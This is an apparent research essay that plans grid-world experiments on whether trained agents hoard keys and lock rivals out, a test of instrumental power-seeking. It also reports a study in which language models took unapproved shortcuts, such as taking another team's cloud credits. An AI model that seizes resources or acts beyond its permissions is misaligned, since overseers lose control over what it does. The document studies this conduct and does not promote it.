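Some agents in *Machine Theory of Mind* were planners rather than trained networks, and used value iteration, which calculates each situation's value from the situations that can follow it and repeats until the values settle. If Blue's behaviour is fixed, the same method gives Red's best policy for every goal before anyone trains an agent. On a 7 × 7 grid with six places for keys and at most five keys in Red's hands, there are 49 × 49 × 64 × 6, or about 920,000, combinations of positions and keys. Blue's keys and the chests add more, but a computer can still handle them. The calculation is worth doing because Turner and colleagues proved their result only for environments with certain symmetries, which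 this world may not have.

Two agents with the same goal can also turn out differently, because training begins from random numbers. If one training run in twenty produced an agent that hoards for no gain, ten runs would miss this about 60 per cent of the time, and sixty runs about 5 per cent. The experiment therefore needs to repeat the training as well as the test games. Tampuu and colleagues averaged their figures over ten games, but apparently trained only one pair of agents for each reward scheme. Langosco and colleagues checked that their agents made the same mistakes across separate training runs. *The Energy Society* used the same five seeds in every condition, so that no condition had an easier set of jobs. For the same reason, every condition here should use the same maps.

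### What each reading predicts

Suppose that each player scores only for the first chest it opens, and that keys are plentiful. Red can pick up a key, open a chest and finish with 8 points, or lock the gate first and finish with 5. If only its own score counts, Red loses 3 points by locking the gate. If λ is 1 and Blue also scores 8 unless it is locked out, Red's reward is 0 when it leaves the gate open and 5 when it locks it.

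Now suppose there is only one key. Each agent has an even chance of reaching it first, and the other scores nothing. Red's own score averages 4 if it races Blue and 5 if it locks the gate first. Locking is therefore Red's better choice even at λ = 0, as the condition x + λL > c implies.

| Setting | Behaviour | Rules reading | Convergence reading | Standing disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys earn points | Spare keys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
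| Keys earn nothing, every chest pays | More than one key per chest | No | No | Yes |
| Keys earn nothing, only the first chest pays, own score | Spare keys | No | No | Yes |
| Blue's loss counts (λ = 1) | Locking the gate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Own score (λ = 0), keys scarce | Locking the gate | No, or under few goals | Yes, under most goals that need a key | Yes |
| Own score (λ = 0), keys plentiful | Locking the gate | No | No | Yes, if earlier training rewarded it |

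The readings make the same predictions when keys or Blue's losses count towards reward. Spare keys also don't help tell the readings apart when keys are scarce and λ is 1, because each one might keep Blue from opening a chest.

The rules and convergence readings differ most when keys are scarce and only an agent's own score counts. They would also differ over hoarding if spare keys might turn out to be useful. Suppose a second chest contains a reward with probability p, and Red finds out only when it is too late to fetch another key. Red loses 1 point by taking a spare key and gains 9 if the chest has a reward, so taking the key is worthwhile when p is above 1/9. The convergence reading predicts that, for most goals that involve using keys, agents will take the spare key when p is above 1/9 and leave it when p is below.

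The most informative case is locking the gate when keys are plentiful and only Red's own score counts. Red loses 3 points, earns nothing from Blue's loss and gains no key it couldn't have had anyway. The convergence reading also predicts no denial here, but only if Blue can't interfere with Red. In a post on a *lower stakes alignment scenario*, Turner imagines an AI confined to the uninhabited half of a universe and argues that it would have no instrumental reason to seek power over people in the other half. The experiment therefore lets only Red lock the gate, because if Blue could lock it too, Red might shut Blue out to protect itself.

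An agent trained only in this setting would probably never learn to lock the gate. The experimenter therefore also has to bring in agents trained in worlds where locking earned reward, and see whether they stop.

### Counting the reward given up

The reward an agent gives up to hoard or deny is a better measure of how strongly it is inclined to do so than a count of keys or locked gates, because some hoarding and denial doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

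When only the first chest pays, an agent that collects k keys and opens one chest takes k steps for the keys and one for the chest, so it gets

10 − (k + 1)

An agent that collects one key scores 8, the best possible score, while one that hoards four spare keys as well scores 4. If it also opened the other four chests, it would finish with 0. Before the cap, the same ten steps would have earned 40.

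Agents also lose points by wandering, and the experimenter has to separate that loss from the loss due to hoarding. The loss from hoarding is the difference between the best possible return and the best return available to an agent that picks up the same number of keys. Suppose Red collects five keys, takes three wrong turns and finishes with 1 point. Its total shortfall is 7 points, 4 from hoarding and 3 from the wrong turns. The loss from denial is the same kind of difference, here the 3 points Red loses by locking the gate when keys are plentiful.

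The size of the step penalty matters too. At 0.1 points a step, an agent loses only 0.4 points by collecting four spare keys. At 2 points a step, an agent with one key gets 6 and an agent with five gets −2, so hoarding loses it 8 points. The trained agents in *Machine Theory of Mind* lost 0.005 for each move and earned 1 for reaching their preferred object. At that rate, four extra steps lose an agent 0.02, so we would learn almost nothing from seeing it take them. Raising the penalty and letting the agents continue learning would show how much reward they will give up for spare keys.

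### Would the agent do it anyway?

The amount of reward an agent gives up can show that its behaviour was wasteful, but not what the behaviour was for. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for this in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They say an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had that outcome been guaranteed. Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He wouldn't light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect.

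In simplified form, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative policy and U the total reward. The agent intended a set of outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the condition.

Suppose Red picks up one key and opens a chest, finishing with 8 points, when it could have ended the game at once with 0. If the experimenter guaranteed Red the chest's 10 points, Red could end the game at once with 10, so it opened the chest for the prize. If Red already had a key, it could skip picking one up and finish with 9, so it picked up the key as a means to the prize.

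The result is different for an agent that collects five keys and finishes with 4 points. Collecting one key would have earned 8 points with nothing guaranteed, so the smallest set that satisfies the condition is empty. The game's reward doesn't explain the spare keys, so the experimenter has to look for a reason in the agent's behaviour.

Ward and colleagues give a second definition for this purpose, which doesn't mention reward. The experimenter fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent behaves differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent plays optimally after every such change and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains. Trained agents rarely meet these conditions exactly, but the test is still useful. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game that rewards reaching a coin, using levels where the coin was always at the far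 end. When the coin was directly in front of the agent, the agent still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did.

In the world of keys and chests, the experimenter could try several guarantees:

- Give Red the chest's prize at the start. If it still collects keys, they were not just a means to the prize.
- Start Red with five keys. If it stops collecting, its behaviour was aimed at having keys, and if it carries on, it may simply have learned to walk onto them.
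- End Blue's game before it begins. If Red still takes spare keys, leaving Blue without any was at most a side effect.
- Give Red a key before the gate opens. If it still locks Blue out at λ = 0, securing a key was not the reason.

When λ is 1 and keys are scarce, Red may lock the gate both to get a key and to lower Blue's score. If the experimenter guarantees only one of these outcomes, Red may still lock the gate for the other, so the experimenter has to guarantee them together as well as separately.

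The test can mislead when a guarantee also gives the agent new information. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed the subject of the text to GPT-4, or shifted the balance between helpfulness and avoiding harm.

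Another of their demonstrations suggests a control. They instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user said the word, but carried on when the user said "apple" instead. In the world of keys and chests, the experimenter could put an open but empty chest in place of the guaranteed prize. If Red reacts the same way to the empty chest as to the prize, it is responding to an unfamiliar scene and not to the guarantee.

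### Other explanations and how to rule them out

**Poor exploration.** An agent that has never tried the best policy can appear to prefer another. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents earned a limited reward for satisfying their needs and could also take an easy action that reset those needs. They learned to keep resetting their needs and stopped solving the task, although solving it was optimal under their reward. Red might likewise keep collecting keys because it has never tried ending the game after one chest. The control is to start some training games with one chest already open and compare Red's score with the planner's.

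The opposite mistake is to conclude that an agent has no tendency to deny when it hasn't learned how. Leibo and colleagues found that attacking a rival in Gathering was harder to learn than picking up apples. Before counting an unlocked gate as evidence that the tendency is absent, the experimenter should check that the same kind of network learns to lock the gate when λ is 1.

If agents hoard because they have had too little training, the reward they give up by hoarding should shrink as training continues. The experimenter should keep training them well after the score levels off and record the shortfall throughout. The experimenter should also turn off deliberate random actions during testing. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, agents still chose 10 per cent of their actions at random at the end of training, from eight possible actions. At that rate, an agent would fire its beam by accident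 about 12 times in a 1,000-step game.

An agent could misread the task, because a trained network usually can't see its own reward. Red can see that keys are plentiful, but it can't see that λ has changed or that only one chest now gives a reward. The game should display λ and the number of chests that will still give a reward. One group of agents should also train on some capped games to learn what the display means. In CoinRun, agents went for the coin much more often when it was placed at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. The experimenter should test each agent first with learning switched off and again after it has had time to adapt.

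**The opponent's policy.** Blue changes as it learns, so the same behaviour by Red can be sensible at one stage of training and wasteful at another. The experimenter should freeze several versions of Blue, such as a fast collector, a slow collector and one that ignores keys, and test every Red against all of them. The planner can then calculate Red's best reply to each. The layout of the grid should vary too, because the rule against sharing a square changed how much agents' interests conflicted in Harris and simonsdsuo's maze.

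### Running it with language models

With language models, the experimenter can set the goal in the instructions. *The Energy Society* changed one sentence, telling agents to maximise either their own energy or the total energy of all agents. With two agents, the second instruction is equivalent to λ = −1 in the notation used here.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) show in *Instrumental Choices* how a controlled test of this kind can work. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team without approval. Eight versions of each task changed one factor at a time. In one version the shortcut was permitted but useless, much like locking the gate when keys are plentiful and only Red's own score counts. They scored the models' behavior from the final state of the system, not from the models'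 written reasoning.

The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could finish the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models seem to take the shortcut more because it is useful than because of a standing disposition, though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases, so averages can hide large differences between models.

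### Results that would count against each reading

The rules reading would be much weaker if agents with most key-using goals locked the gate when keys were scarce and λ was 0. The behaviour would then not depend on rewarding keys or Blue's loss, and it would not be a quirk of one goal. A defender could still say that the world was built to make locking useful.

The planner could produce evidence against the convergence reading before any agent is trained. If collecting spare keys and locking the gate were the best policy for only a few goals, even when keys are scarce and there is a chance that a second chest is rewarded, the convergence claim would be false in this world. If the planner showed that these actions helped with most goals, but trained agents that had passed the capability check still left the gate open, this would support Thorstad's distinction between what helps an agent and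 what it pursues.

It would be hard to defend the claim that agents have a standing disposition if they stopped taking spare keys soon after the cap, or as soon as each step lost them more points. The claim would be supported if agents understood the display, had time to adapt and still gave up several points for keys they couldn't use. Locking the gate when keys were plentiful and λ was 0 would be stronger evidence, especially if agents kept doing it after the experimenter had guaranteed Red a key. If only agents trained at λ = 1 did this, the disposition would have come from the earlier scoring, which would support the rules reading's account of its origin.

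### What no game can settle

Because the experimenter chooses the goals, no version of this experiment can show what share of the goals people will give to AI systems are like opening a chest rather than standing on a square. Adding more worlds would help, but someone would have to design those too. Harris similarly limits the conclusions of the maze experiments to "the settings we looked at".

Game agents may also fit the theory better than other AI systems do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that the best-known theorems about power-seeking assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards, or one that training has pushed to do so. An agent trained by reinforcement learning in a small grid meets the second condition by design, but an AI system that learned mostly from human writing may not.

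A negative result would also have limits. An agent trained in one small grid could show no standing disposition even if a system trained on thousands of tasks that reward gathering would develop one, as Ngo and colleagues predict. Red can gain at most a few keys and a locked gate, so how much it gives up for spare keys wouldn't show how much a far more capable system would give up for money or computing power.
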